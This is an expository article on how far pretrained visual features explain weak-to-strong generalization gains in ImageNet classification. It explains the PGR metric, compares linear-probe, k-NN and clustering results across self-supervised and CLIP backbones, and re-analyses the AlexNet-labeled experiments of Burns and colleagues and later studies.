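# How much pretrained visual features explain weak-to-strong gains in image classification

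## Weak labelers, pretrained students and the question of what causes the gain

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a model trained on the predictions of a less accurate model becomes more accurate than that model. One setting where it occurs is image classification, in which a program assigns each photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". One explanation is that the stronger model already groups similar images together before it receives any labels, because it has been pretrained, meaning that it first went through a long phase of training on large collections of images. If pretraining has grouped cats with cats and buses with buses, even labels with many errors may be enough to identify each group. How much of the effect this explains is unsettled, partly because the explanation combines several different claims.

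*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, describes the usual form of the experiment. Researchers train a small or old model, the weak labeler, on images with correct labels. They then record its predictions on new images, mistakes included, and train a stronger pretrained model, the student, on those predictions as though they were correct. For comparison, they train a second copy of the pretrained model on the same new images with correct labels. They then measure the accuracy of all three models on test images that none of them has trained on.

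The experiment comes from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The usual training methods rely on people to judge a model's behavior, but people may judge poorly when the model is more capable than they are. Burns and colleagues give the example of a million lines of complicated code, which no reviewer could fully check. In the experiment, the weak labeler stands in for the human reviewer. The experimenters have the correct answers, so they can measure how much the student outperforms the weak labeler, which would be impossible if the supervisor were the best judge available.

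The paper gives two reasons why the stand-in is imperfect. A future system trained on human writing may predict human errors very well and so copy them more readily than today's students copy a small model's errors. The pretraining data of language models also includes human answers to many of the test tasks, which may make the right behavior artificially easy to bring out. Image models pretrained without labels avoid this second problem, so the paper includes a small test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with AlexNet, an old network, as the labeler.

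A student trained on weak labels won't necessarily be more accurate than those labels. With unlimited images, a flexible enough student would learn to reproduce the labeler, including its errors. The student can do better only if something about it, or the brevity of its training, keeps it from copying the labeler perfectly.

### Gain, ceiling and performance gap recovered

The gain is the student's accuracy minus the weak labeler's, in percentage points. The ceiling is the accuracy of the comparison copy that trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues put the two together in a ratio, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

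$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{weak labeler accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak labeler accuracy}}$$

If a labeler classifies 60% of the test images correctly, its student 69%, and the ceiling is 78%, the student gains 9 points out of a possible 18, so PGR is 50%. A PGR of zero means that the student is no better than its labeler, and a PGR of 100% means that it reaches the ceiling despite the labeler's mistakes. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its labeler. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports this in 11 of 19 cases on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with artificially corrupted photographs.

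If the same labeler trains a better student, with a ceiling of 90%, and that student reaches 72%, the gain rises from 9 points to 12 but PGR falls from 50% to 40%. PGR falls even though the new student is more accurate, because the ceiling rose by 12 points and the student's accuracy by only 3. The same thing happened in the ImageNet test by Burns and colleagues, where the stronger of two students had the larger gain (7.6 points against 4.1) but the lower PGR (41.5% against 57.8%).

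PGR is also unstable when the labeler's accuracy is close to the ceiling. With a labeler at 60%, a student at 61% and a ceiling at 62%, PGR is again 50%, but classifying a few more or fewer test images correctly would change it a lot. PGR is hard to interpret without the three accuracies used to compute it.

Turning the formula around gives

$$\text{gain} = \text{PGR} \times (\text{ceiling} - \text{weak labeler accuracy})$$

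so a gain can grow because the ceiling rises or because the student recovers more of the distance to it. Better features could do either.

### Features, linear probes and full fine-tuning

An image classifier of this kind has two parts. A large pretrained network, the backbone, turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a much smaller classifier predicts a class from them. One widely used backbone, the ViT-B vision transformer, outputs 768 features per image.

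If the backbone outputs only two numbers per image, each image can be plotted as a point on a plane. If the cats form a cloud at the lower left and the dogs a cloud at the upper right, a straight line can divide them, and the classes are linearly separable. If the dogs form a ring around the cats, no straight line can separate them, although a rule based on distance from the center would do so perfectly. With 768 numbers, the line becomes a flat surface in a higher-dimensional space, and separability becomes a matter of degree, measured by the share of images that fall on the correct side of the best such surface.

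Researchers look for this surface with a linear probe. They freeze the backbone, so that the dots stay where they are, and train only a linear classifier on top. For each class, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the features and adds a constant to get a score, then picks the class with the highest score. With 768 features and 1,000 classes, the classifier has about 769,000 adjustable numbers, compared with roughly 85 million in the backbone. Full fine-tuning adjusts both the backbone and the classifier, so the dots can move, and training can straighten out the ring of dogs until a line divides it from the cats.

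The difference between linear probing and fine-tuning can be large. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares the two using correct ImageNet labels and the same pretrained backbone. The linear probe reached 73.5% accuracy and full fine-tuning reached 84.9%. Fine-tuning only the last of the backbone's 24 blocks reached 81.0%. A backbone pretrained with another method, MoCo v3, had higher linear probe accuracy but fell behind when even one block was fine-tuned. Linear separability therefore measures how accessible class information is to a very simple classifier, which can miss much of the information in the backbone.

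The ceiling therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the backbone. With a labeler at 60%, a student at 69% would have a PGR of 67% under the 73.5% ceiling and 36% under the 84.9% one. The choice of procedure also determines what can be learned about pretraining from an experiment. A linear probe leaves the pretrained features unchanged, whereas full fine-tuning on the weak labels may improve or damage them. Much of the mathematical work treats the features as fixed. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) is an exception, and analyzes how training on weak labels brings out features the model already has from pretraining.

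The sheet of paper also begins to show how a student could beat its labels. Suppose the labeler gets three images in ten wrong, scattered at random through both clouds. Most dots in each cloud still have the right label, and the line that best fits the labels still runs through the gap between the clouds. The student then classifies nearly everything correctly after training on labels that were 70% accurate. Now suppose the labeler instead calls every white cat a dog, and the white cats sit along the edge of the cat cloud nearest the dogs. A line can shift to cut that edge off, so the student copies the mistake. The clouds are equally separable in both cases, but the error structure, the pattern of the labeler's mistakes, is different.

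### Two kinds of pretraining

Self-supervised pretraining uses images alone. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, a method that uses two copies of one network. The program cuts two large crops and several small ones from each photograph, with random changes of color and blur. The first copy receives all the crops and the second only the large ones, and each outputs a probability distribution over unnamed categories with no fixed meaning. Training adjusts the first copy until its output for one crop matches the second copy's output for a different crop of the same photograph. The second copy's weights are a slowly moving average of the first's. The two copies are called student and teacher, but neither is the student of a weak-to-strong experiment. Two corrections to the second copy's output prevent the copies from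 giving the same answer for every image. To match a crop of a dog's ear with one of the whole dog, the network has to extract information that the two crops share, and this information is often related to the image's class.

He and colleagues train masked autoencoders differently. They cut an image into small patches, hide 75% of them at random, and train an encoder and a small decoder to fill in the missing pixels. Hiding so many patches matters because a network can guess a single missing patch from its neighbors without recognizing anything. After training, they discard the decoder and use the encoder as the backbone. Since the target is pixels, nothing in the training directly rewards features that form neat clusters, which fits with the 11-point gap between linear probing and full fine-tuning. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) combined DINO's matching of crops with the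 hiding of patches, but trained the network to predict the averaged copy's output for the hidden patches instead of their pixels. They designed the resulting features for use without any fine-tuning.

Self-supervised pretraining can still depend heavily on human selection of images. Caron and colleagues pretrained DINO on ImageNet without the labels, but people had collected those images class by class. The DINOv2 team started with 1.2 billion web images and built a training set of 142 million by retrieving those that resembled images in ImageNet and other curated collections. A student with such a backbone has therefore been pretrained without class names but on many images chosen because they resemble those in the test.

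CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) learns from images paired with text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million such pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each training step compares every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, pulling each image's features toward those of its own text and away from those of the other 32,767. After training, CLIP can classify an image by encoding the class names as text and choosing the name whose features are closest to the image's. Its accuracy at this, with no training on the task, is called zero-shot accuracy. Because CLIP learns from text, its supervision is much closer to class labels than DINO's. The team also found its pairs with 500,000 search queries that included every entry in WordNet,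 the dictionary database from which ImageNet takes its classes. The concern that the pretraining data already contains the answers therefore applies fully to a CLIP student.

### Three claims about features

The claim that pretrained features cause the gain can mean that they raise the highest accuracy the student can reach, that they make the labeler's mistakes hard to copy, or that no gain occurs without pretraining. Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others, and different observations would count against each.

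The ceiling claim is the least controversial. A linear probe on poor features does badly even with correct labels, so it has little room to outperform its labeler, and better features give it more. The claim would be in doubt if researchers kept the labeler and the images fixed, swapped in backbones with ever higher ceilings, and saw no change in the gain. Burns and colleagues found something close to this outside vision. When they trained language models to solve chess puzzles using labels from their smallest models, larger students did hardly better than smaller ones and PGR stayed near zero, so a high ceiling makes a gain possible but is not enough to produce one.

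The gain is the share of test images that only the student gets right minus the share that only the labeler gets right. In the invented case above, the student might correct 15 of the labeler's 40 errors in every hundred images and spoil 6 of the labeler's 60 correct answers, for a gain of 9. According to the copying claim, well-grouped features lead the student to correct many errors because the errors do not line up with anything a simple classifier can pick out. Evidence against the claim would be equal gains for random errors and for errors that follow a visible trait such as white fur, with the labeler's accuracy held constant. It would also count against the claim if students with well-grouped features repeated the labeler's errors as often as students with poorly grouped ones. In language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer of the labeler's errors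 than smaller students did. This agrees with the claim but does not isolate it, because a model that is more accurate for any reason will tend to repeat fewer errors, so a clean comparison needs students with similar ceilings.

The pretraining claim, which is the strongest, holds that a larger or better-designed student gets no gain unless it has been pretrained. A single student that starts from random weights and beats its labeler would refute it as a general rule. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for the claim using language models in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They took 471 snapshots of two models at successive stages of pretraining, froze the backbone, and trained a linear classifier on each using weak labels. Students built on the earliest snapshots failed to beat the labeler, but later ones succeeded. On one task, the linear-probe accuracy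 of one model's snapshots accounted for about 90% of the variation in student performance.

That is good evidence that features matter, but it bears on the ceiling claim at least as much as on the pretraining claim. A linear classifier can learn very little from the features of a barely trained frozen backbone, whatever the labels. The paper's mathematical argument also bears on the ceiling, since it shows that in a certain class of hard problems a student with random starting weights learns nothing even from correct labels.

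Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* that weak-to-strong gains occur without pretraining in two-layer networks whose lower layer is random and never trained. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculated how large the gains can be in such networks. The pretraining claim is therefore false as a universal rule, but Yao and colleagues limit theirs to large language models. It is still an open question how much of the gain in image classifiers of practical size would remain without pretraining.

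In experiments by He and colleagues, a large vision transformer trained with correct labels for all of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images reached 82.5% accuracy from random weights and 84.9% after masked pretraining. One way to test what causes the gain would be to train both versions on the same weak labels for those images. If the pretrained one came out far ahead, the 2.4-point gap between their accuracies with correct labels could explain very little of its lead.

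## How much class information the features hold before any weak label is used

Researchers usually measure the class information in a frozen backbone with a linear probe or with k-nearest-neighbor classification (k-NN), which involves no training. Both methods rely on correct labels. *Growing to See* (2026) describes the current routine for ImageNet. For k-NN, the team stores the features of all 1,281,167 training images and finds the k most similar ones for each of the 50,000 validation images. The predicted class is decided by a vote among the neighbors' labels, with closer neighbors counting for more. The team tries four values of k, from 10 to 200, and reports the best result. It also trains seven linear probes at different learning rates and reports the best one. Because the team uses the validation images to pick the best results, both reported accuracies are slightly high.

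Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. The accuracies below come from Oquab and colleagues. iBOT and Mugs are self-supervised methods in the same family as DINO, and OpenCLIP is a public reproduction of CLIP. ImageNet-22k is the full ImageNet collection, with 14 million images in about 22,000 classes.

| Backbone | Pretraining images | k-NN accuracy | Linear-probe accuracy |
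|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder (ViT-H) | ImageNet | 49.4% | 76.6% |
| DINO (ViT-S) | ImageNet | 78.6% | 79.2% |
| Mugs (ViT-L) | ImageNet | 80.2% | 82.1% |
| iBOT (ViT-L) | ImageNet-22k | 72.9% | 82.3% |
| CLIP (ViT-L) | 400 million with text | 79.8% | 84.3% |
| OpenCLIP (ViT-G) | 2 billion with text | 83.2% | 86.2% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-g) | 142 million selected | 83.5% | 86.5% |

Even the lowest linear-probe accuracy here is 20 points above the 56.6% of AlexNet, which Burns and colleagues used as their weak labeler.

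Newer backbones have added only a few points. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports linear-probe accuracies of 88.4% for DINOv3, a self-supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters, 89.1% for SigLIP 2 and 89.3% for Perception Encoder. The last two learn from image-text pairs, as CLIP does. The same paper reports 87.3% for DINOv2 instead of 86.5%, so differences in testing account for nearly a point of the apparent progress. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) also reports 89.3%, so the best accuracy has barely moved since Perception Encoder.

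Differences among backbones of the same size are also small. For base-size models, *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) gives 83.6% for DINOv3, 82.5% for DINOv2 and 82.0% for SigLIP 2. Swapping one of these for another would hardly change the highest accuracy a student with frozen features could reach.

### Nearest neighbors as the stricter test

High k-NN accuracy is stronger evidence of ready-made groups than high linear-probe accuracy. Suppose a backbone outputs two numbers for each of a hundred photographs: brightness, from 0 to 1,000, and class, which is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. A linear probe trained on correct labels learns to ignore brightness and separates the animals perfectly. But the nearest neighbors of a dark cat photograph are other dark photographs, about half of which show dogs, so k-NN does little better than chance. The features contain the class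 but don't group the images by it, and the probe relied on correct labels to learn which number to use. A student trained on weak labels has to learn this from less accurate labels.

Masked autoencoders somewhat resemble this example. Their k-NN accuracy is 27 points below their linear-probe accuracy, while the gap for DINO is less than one point. In a comparison by Caron and colleagues, a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels scored 79.8% on both tests, as one would expect if training had arranged its features by class.

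Two backbones can have the same linear separability but different grouping. Mugs and iBOT are within 0.2 points of each other on the linear probe, but Mugs is 7.3 points ahead on k-NN. Oquab and colleagues produced a better-matched pair while developing DINOv2. Both models were trained on ImageNet-22k, and changes to the training recipe and network raised k-NN accuracy from 74.5% to 78.7% while linear-probe accuracy stayed at about 83%. Testing whether well-grouped features make a labeler's mistakes hard to copy requires models with similar ceilings, which such a pair would provide.

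Some of the gap between the two tests arises because some features have much larger values than others. In the invented example, dividing brightness by 1,000 would let k-NN tell the cats from the dogs. Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, tested 26 backbones with and without this kind of correction. It greatly helped some, especially those that had learned by filling in hidden parts of images, and made no significant difference to others. With the correction, the two tests ranked the backbones almost identically (rank correlation 0.99). k-NN accuracy can therefore be low even when the features do form groups, because a few large values obscure them. Models that learn from pixels can also produce well-grouped features. One such model in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025)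 reaches a k-NN accuracy of 68.4%.

### Grouping images without labels

k-NN still depends on more than a million correct labels, and it tests only small neighborhoods. If photographs of school buses formed fifty separate clumps, k-NN could classify all of them correctly, but a weak labeler would have to name all fifty clumps. Clustering is a test of larger groups, because it divides the images into a fixed number of groups without using labels.

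Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Deep Image Clustering using Pretrained Models*, introduced a clustering method called TEMI. It starts by finding each image's 25 nearest neighbors in the frozen features, on the assumption that most of them belong to the same class. It then trains a small network to assign each image probabilities over 1,000 unnamed clusters. At each step, the program picks an image $x$ and one of its neighbors $x'$, and adjusts the network to increase

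$$\log \sum_{c} \frac{q(c \mid x)\, q(c \mid x')}{q(c)}$$

where $q(c \mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ belongs to cluster $c$, and $q(c)$ is that cluster's share of all images. The product on top is large when the network confidently puts both images in the same cluster. The division prevents the network from putting everything in one cluster. If it did, every term for that cluster would be 1 and the logarithm would be 0. If it sorted all pairs correctly into 1,000 equal clusters, each with a share of 0.001, the logarithm would be about 6.9. TEMI trains 50 such networks at once and uses their combined predictions to give less weight to neighbors that probably belong to different classes.

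The clusters have no names, so scoring them requires the true labels. A program finds the one-to-one pairing of clusters and classes that gives the highest accuracy on the validation images. A score of 60% means that 60% of the images would be classified correctly if someone who knew the true labels named the clusters.

With a DINO backbone, TEMI reached 58.4% and k-means clustering reached 52.3%. TEMI reached 61.6% with MSN, another self-supervised backbone. Caron and colleagues report 76.1% for k-NN and 78.2% for a linear probe on a DINO backbone of the same design. In these features, images in a small neighborhood share a class much more often than images in one of the 1,000 clusters do.

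Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić (2024), in *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer*, took a different approach with a method called TURTLE. Linear classifiers on pretrained features work well for many categories that people use, so TURTLE searches for a way of dividing the images that a linear classifier can learn easily. It works as follows:

1. The program assigns every image probabilities over 1,000 unnamed classes, using a linear function of the frozen features.
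2. It trains a separate linear classifier to reproduce those assignments.
3. It measures the classifier's remaining error and changes the assignments to reduce it.
4. It repeats the last two steps many times.

A classifier could trivially fit labels that put every image in one class, so TURTLE also rewards spreading the images evenly over the classes. For two classes, and under simplifying assumptions, the paper shows that this search favors divisions with a wide margin, or empty gap, between the two groups. TURTLE can use several backbones at once, with one linear classifier for each. With features from CLIP and DINOv2, it reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet after less than five minutes of training. Across 26 datasets, its accuracy with CLIP features correlated at 0.87 with that of a linear probe on the same features, so TURTLE tended to do better without labels on tasks whose classes were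 more linearly separable.

CLIP has learned from text, so the 72.9% does not come from images alone. Baydar and Akbas (2025), in *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles*, report 69.1% for TURTLE with DINOv2 features only. They reached 70.4% with DINOv2, mainly by changing how TEMI selects neighbors and by combining the 50 clusterings. In another run, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 81.2% when they used the true labels to pick each image's neighbors but still gave the network no labels to predict. A linear probe on a DINOv2 backbone of the same size reaches 86.3%, so wrong neighbors seem to account for about two thirds of the gap between clustering and a linear probe.

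These methods get some help because researchers give them the number of classes, and both TEMI and TURTLE favor clusters of similar size. As *Scaling Up Deep Clustering Methods Beyond ImageNet-1K* (2024) notes, ImageNet's 1,000 classes are balanced, so that preference is correct for that dataset.

Clustering also recovers only the groups that stand out visually. Each small image in CIFAR-100 has two labels, one from 100 narrow classes and one from 20 broad ones. One broad class, household electrical devices, includes clocks, lamps and telephones. Baydar and Akbas reached 88.1% on the narrow classes but only 74.2% on the broad ones. TEMI with DINO features reached 63.2% on the broad classes, while a linear probe on the same backbone reached 89.5%. The features contain enough information to identify the broad classes, but weak labels would have to show that clocks and lamps belong together.

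### Naming the groups with a poor labeler

Suppose pretraining had sorted 40,000 images into 1,000 pure clusters of 40, one for each class. A labeler with AlexNet's accuracy of 56.6% labels every image, and the student then gives each image the most common label in its cluster. If the labeler's mistakes are spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes, an average cluster has about 23 correct labels, and few wrong labels appear more than once. The chance that the correct label fails to be the most common in any given cluster is below one in 100 billion. The student would be almost perfectly accurate, a gain of 43.4 points over the labeler.

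The vote is less reliable if the mistakes are concentrated in one wrong class. If the labeler labels 56.6% of tabby cat images correctly and the rest as "tiger cat", the correct label wins in only about 80% of clusters of 40 images. It would almost always win in larger clusters of roughly 1,300 images, the number of training images ImageNet has per class.

More images don't help if the labeler usually mistakes one class for another. A labeler with an average accuracy of 56.6% could be right 80% of the time in 610 classes and only 20% of the time in the other 390, where it usually gives the same wrong name. The vote would then name 610 clusters correctly and 390 incorrectly, giving the student an accuracy of 61%, a gain of just 4.4 points. The clusters are as pure and the labeler is as accurate as before, so the tenfold difference in the gain comes only from how the labeler's errors are distributed.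 Real labelers fall between these extremes, depending on the mistakes they make.

Real clusters are also much less pure than these. If weak labels only named the 1,000 clusters that TEMI found in DINO's features, the student could hardly do better than 58.4%, less than two points above AlexNet. The stronger student in the ImageNet test by Burns and colleagues reached 64.2%, though with a somewhat better DINO backbone. This suggests that the weak labels did more than name 1,000 large groups. They may have named many smaller, purer groups, or helped separate classes that the features leave mixed.

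### How class information gets into the pretraining data

The grouping could come from the pretraining method or from the choice of images. DINO learns by matching crops of the same image, which suits ImageNet because most of its photographs show one main object, so two crops usually show parts of that object. In a busy street scene, one crop might show a bus and the other a shop window.

Oquab and colleagues selected web images for DINOv2 by typically taking the four most similar to each image in a large curated collection, as judged by a self-supervised network trained on ImageNet-22k. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues started from about 17 billion Instagram images. They combined a broad, balanced sample with images similar to those in chosen datasets, and added several public datasets in full. One training step in ten used only ImageNet images. The collection of 161 million images in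 *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) also includes all of ImageNet's training images and 13 million more from the larger ImageNet collection.

In CLIP's data, the text paired with a photograph of a tabby cat may well include the words "tabby cat". Radford and colleagues included at most 20,000 image-text pairs per search query, which kept common subjects from displacing rare ones.

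ImageNet's labels also have an indirect influence. Oquab and colleagues point out that researchers developed most self-supervised methods while checking their accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, and the team tuned DINOv2 for k-NN accuracy. The labels helped researchers choose which training recipes to keep, even though they were not used in training.

Still, none of this is the same as training on the classification task. DINO's training does not specify that there are 1,000 classes, what they are called or where the boundaries between them lie. CLIP learns to match images with whole texts, and many of those texts have nothing to do with ImageNet's classes. DINOv2 also removed near-duplicates of the test images from its web collection.

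Oquab and colleagues tested how much the choice of pretraining images matters by training the same backbone for the same number of steps on different collections. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet was 85.9% after pretraining on ImageNet-22k, and fell only to 85.3% when they removed all images of the 1,000 test classes. The backbone therefore does not need the exact classes. This result does not show that it could do without curation, because the remaining images still came from a curated collection full of related objects. With 142 million random web images, accuracy was 83.3%.

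In the second experiment, Siméoni and colleagues also measured k-NN accuracy:

| Pretraining images for DINOv3 | k-NN accuracy | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected | 80.1% | 84.8% |
| Balanced sample | 79.4% | 85.4% |
| Similar to chosen datasets | 84.0% | 86.7% |
| Full mixture | 84.6% | 87.2% |

The full mixture improved k-NN accuracy by 4.5 points and linear-probe accuracy by 2.4, so the choice of images affected grouping more than linear separability. Balance alone did not improve grouping. Nearly all of the gain appeared when the team retrieved images similar to those in chosen datasets. But k-NN accuracy was 80.1% without any selection, so most of the grouping on ImageNet does not depend on selection. The full mixture helped far more with narrower classes, raising accuracy from 70.1% to 87.0% on iNaturalist 2021, a dataset of plant and animal species.

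"Unselected" images are also a biased sample of the visual world. The DINOv3 pool consists of public Instagram posts, which had already passed the platform's content moderation, and people generally post pictures of something in particular. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* describes a pool of 2 billion web images with a different bias, dominated by product photographs and text-heavy images such as documents. On tasks that require a prediction for every pixel, such as estimating depth, pretraining on that pool worked less well than pretraining on the larger version of ImageNet until the team applied a simple selection procedure.

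## ImageNet experiments with frozen self-supervised features

The image experiments began with a short appendix by Burns and colleagues, written to check that their results were not limited to language models. Their labeler was AlexNet, a 2012 network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images with their correct labels. They recorded its predictions for the 50,000 validation images, which it had not seen in training. They used 40,000 of those images, about 40 per class, to train students and kept the other 10,000 for testing.

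Both students were linear probes on frozen DINO backbones. One backbone was ResNet-50, a convolutional network like AlexNet but much deeper, and the other was ViT-B/8, a vision transformer. The labeler and the backbones were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, but only the labeler was trained with class labels. To get the ceilings, the team trained the same probes on the correct labels of the 40,000 images.

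AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The ResNet-50 student reached 60.7%, with a ceiling of 63.7%, and the ViT-B/8 student reached 64.2%, with a ceiling of 74.9%. A DINO transformer of nearly the same design as ViT-B/8 reaches 78.2% when its probe trains on the full training set, so training on only 40 labels per class probably lowers accuracy by a few points even when all the labels are correct.

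### A larger gain but a smaller share

The ViT-B/8 student had a larger gain than the ResNet-50 student but a lower PGR. Switching from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/8 raised accuracy by 11.2 points with correct labels (the ceiling) but by only 3.5 points with weak labels, less than a third as much.

Training on AlexNet's labels instead of correct ones lowered the ResNet-50 student's accuracy by 3.0 points and the ViT-B/8 student's by 10.7. The student with better features lost more, which is the opposite of what one might expect if better features mainly made a labeler's mistakes harder to copy. But a student that is more accurate when trained on correct labels also has more accuracy to lose. The ResNet-50 probe misclassifies 36% of the test images even after training on correct labels, and copying AlexNet's mistakes on those images doesn't lower its accuracy further.

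The two students also differed in ways that have little to do with how well pretraining had grouped the images:

- **Architecture.** ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, as AlexNet is, and ViT-B/8 is a transformer.
- **Number of features.** ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 features per image and ViT-B/8 outputs 768, so the probes had about 2.05 million and 769,000 adjustable numbers.
- **Length of training.** The ResNet-50 probe trained for 20 epochs, or passes through the images, and the ViT-B/8 probe for 5. With 128 images per update, that is about 6,250 updates against 1,560.

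A larger probe and longer training both make it easier to memorize wrong labels, so these differences should have hurt the ResNet-50 student, yet it recovered the larger share. The differences could also have affected the ceilings. Because the two backbones differ in so many respects, the experiment can't show how much of the extra 3.5 points came from better-grouped features. The paper also reports only one accuracy for each student, with no measure of variation between runs.

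### The same backbones with different training

Later experiments with AlexNet and the same two backbones help separate the effect of the features from that of the training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon and colleagues mainly study unfamiliar images, but they also ran the ordinary ImageNet experiment for comparison. With ResNet-50, they used the standard pretrained AlexNet and averaged over five random splits of the validation images. With ViT-B/8, they replaced AlexNet's final layer with a randomly initialized one, trained AlexNet for 20 epochs on correct labels, and averaged over ten runs.

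| Backbone | Experiment | Labeler | Student | Ceiling | Gain (points) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Burns and colleagues | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 | 57.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Jeon and colleagues | 56.3% | about 62.0% | 64.0% | 5.7 | 74.0% |
| ViT-B/8 | Burns and colleagues | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 | 41.5% |
| ViT-B/8 | Jeon and colleagues | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% | 11.9 | 61.0% |

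(The 62.0% is calculated from the other figures in its row.)

The better backbone again had the larger gain and the smaller PGR, so that pattern does not depend on one team's settings, but the sizes of the gain and PGR do. For ResNet-50, the student's accuracy rose by only about 1.3 points, but PGR rose by 16 points because the labeler and ceiling are less than 8 points apart. PGR had a standard deviation of 5.7 points across the five splits, so the choice of test images probably does not explain the whole difference.

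The two ViT-B/8 results are more informative because neither more accurate labels nor a higher ceiling can explain the difference between them. In the later experiment, the labeler was 1.7 points less accurate and the ceiling 0.4 points lower than in the original, yet the student was 2.6 points more accurate. The two students did about equally well when trained on correct labels, but the later one lost less accuracy when trained on AlexNet's labels.

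Training settings are a likely cause. Burns and colleagues trained the ViT-B/8 probe for 5 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001. Jeon and colleagues tried four learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001, and between 30 and 100 epochs, then chose the combination with the lowest loss on validation images. If those images had correct labels, choosing settings this way gave the student some help that a weak labeler could not provide. The new final layer may also have changed which mistakes AlexNet made.

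Across the ten runs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.8 points for the labelers and 0.1 for the students. The labelers differed only in their final layer, so much of the variation between them may have come from mistakes specific to one run, which the students apparently did not pick up. This fits the idea that a student filters out erratic mistakes, but it does not show what happens to mistakes that all ten labelers made.

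Jeon and colleagues also compared several training methods on the same ViT-B/8 features:

| Training method | Student accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian combination of three labelers | 50.0% | −24.0% |
| Bootstrapping through ResNet-50 | 65.7% | 55.4% |
| Plain training on one labeler | 66.8% | 61.0% |
| Average of three labelers | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Adaptive confidence loss | 67.9% | 65.9% |
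| RAVEN, three labelers | 67.9% | 66.3% |
| Confidence loss | 68.3% | 68.1% |
| RAVEN, seven labelers | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| Co-supervised learning, seven labelers | 68.6% | 69.5% |

Burns and colleagues' confidence loss trains the student on a mixture of the labeler's prediction and the student's own current choice. If the labeler classifies a photograph as a dog and the student classifies it as a cat, equal weights make the training target half dog and half cat, so the student is penalized less for keeping its answer. The weight on the student's choice starts at zero and rises during the first fifth of training, because an untrained classifier's choices are useless. *Vision Superalignment* (2024) introduced an adaptive version that adjusts the balance as training proceeds. RAVEN, Jeon and colleagues' own method, learns how much weight to give each of several labelers.

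On ImageNet, the confidence loss improved on plain training by 1.4 points, almost as much as using seven labelers did. The loss works only if the student's own predictions are often right when they conflict with the labels, which depends on the pretrained features. The gain therefore cannot simply be divided between the loss and the features.

In bootstrapping, AlexNet's labels train a ResNet-50 student, whose predictions then train the ViT-B/8 student. This final student was 1.1 points worse than one trained directly on AlexNet's labels. The result was somewhat unexpected, because ResNet-50 students outperformed AlexNet in both sets of experiments, so their labels were probably more accurate. Possibly, because both DINO backbones learned in the same way, ViT-B/8 copies ResNet-50's remaining mistakes more easily. The Bayesian method did much worse, leaving the student about 5 points below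 its labelers. Jeon and colleagues wrote their own implementation, so the method itself may not be at fault, but the result does show that good frozen features don't guarantee a gain.

In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) changed the classifier as well as the loss. They jointly trained 100 linear classifiers on the frozen features and averaged their probabilities using learned weights. For ViT-B/8 on ImageNet, this combined classifier has about 77 million trainable parameters, nearly as many as the backbone. It can also produce decision boundaries that a single linear probe can't.

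Their loss measures disagreement between the student's and the labeler's probabilities in the reverse of the usual direction. For probabilities $q$ from the labeler and $p$ from the student, ordinary training in effect minimizes

$$\sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

where $c$ runs over the classes. Mulgund and Pabbaraju minimized

$$\sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Suppose the labeler gives "tabby" 60% and "tiger cat" 40%, and the student gives them 99% and 1%. The ordinary loss is 1.18 and the reversed loss is 0.46. If the labeler and student swap predictions, the ordinary loss is 0.46 and the reversed loss is 1.18. The reversed loss therefore penalizes a student less than the ordinary loss does when the student is more confident than its labeler, and more when it is less confident.

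Mulgund and Pabbaraju chose this loss because it let them prove a relationship between misfit and gain, but it also seems to have helped in practice. Averaged over ten runs, their ViT-B/8 student exceeded the original experiment's 64.2%, and they say the two set-ups differed only in how the classifier was trained. They did not test the reversed loss and the 100 classifiers separately in this comparison, so either could be responsible. Their ViT-B/8 student also outperformed their ResNet-50 student on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

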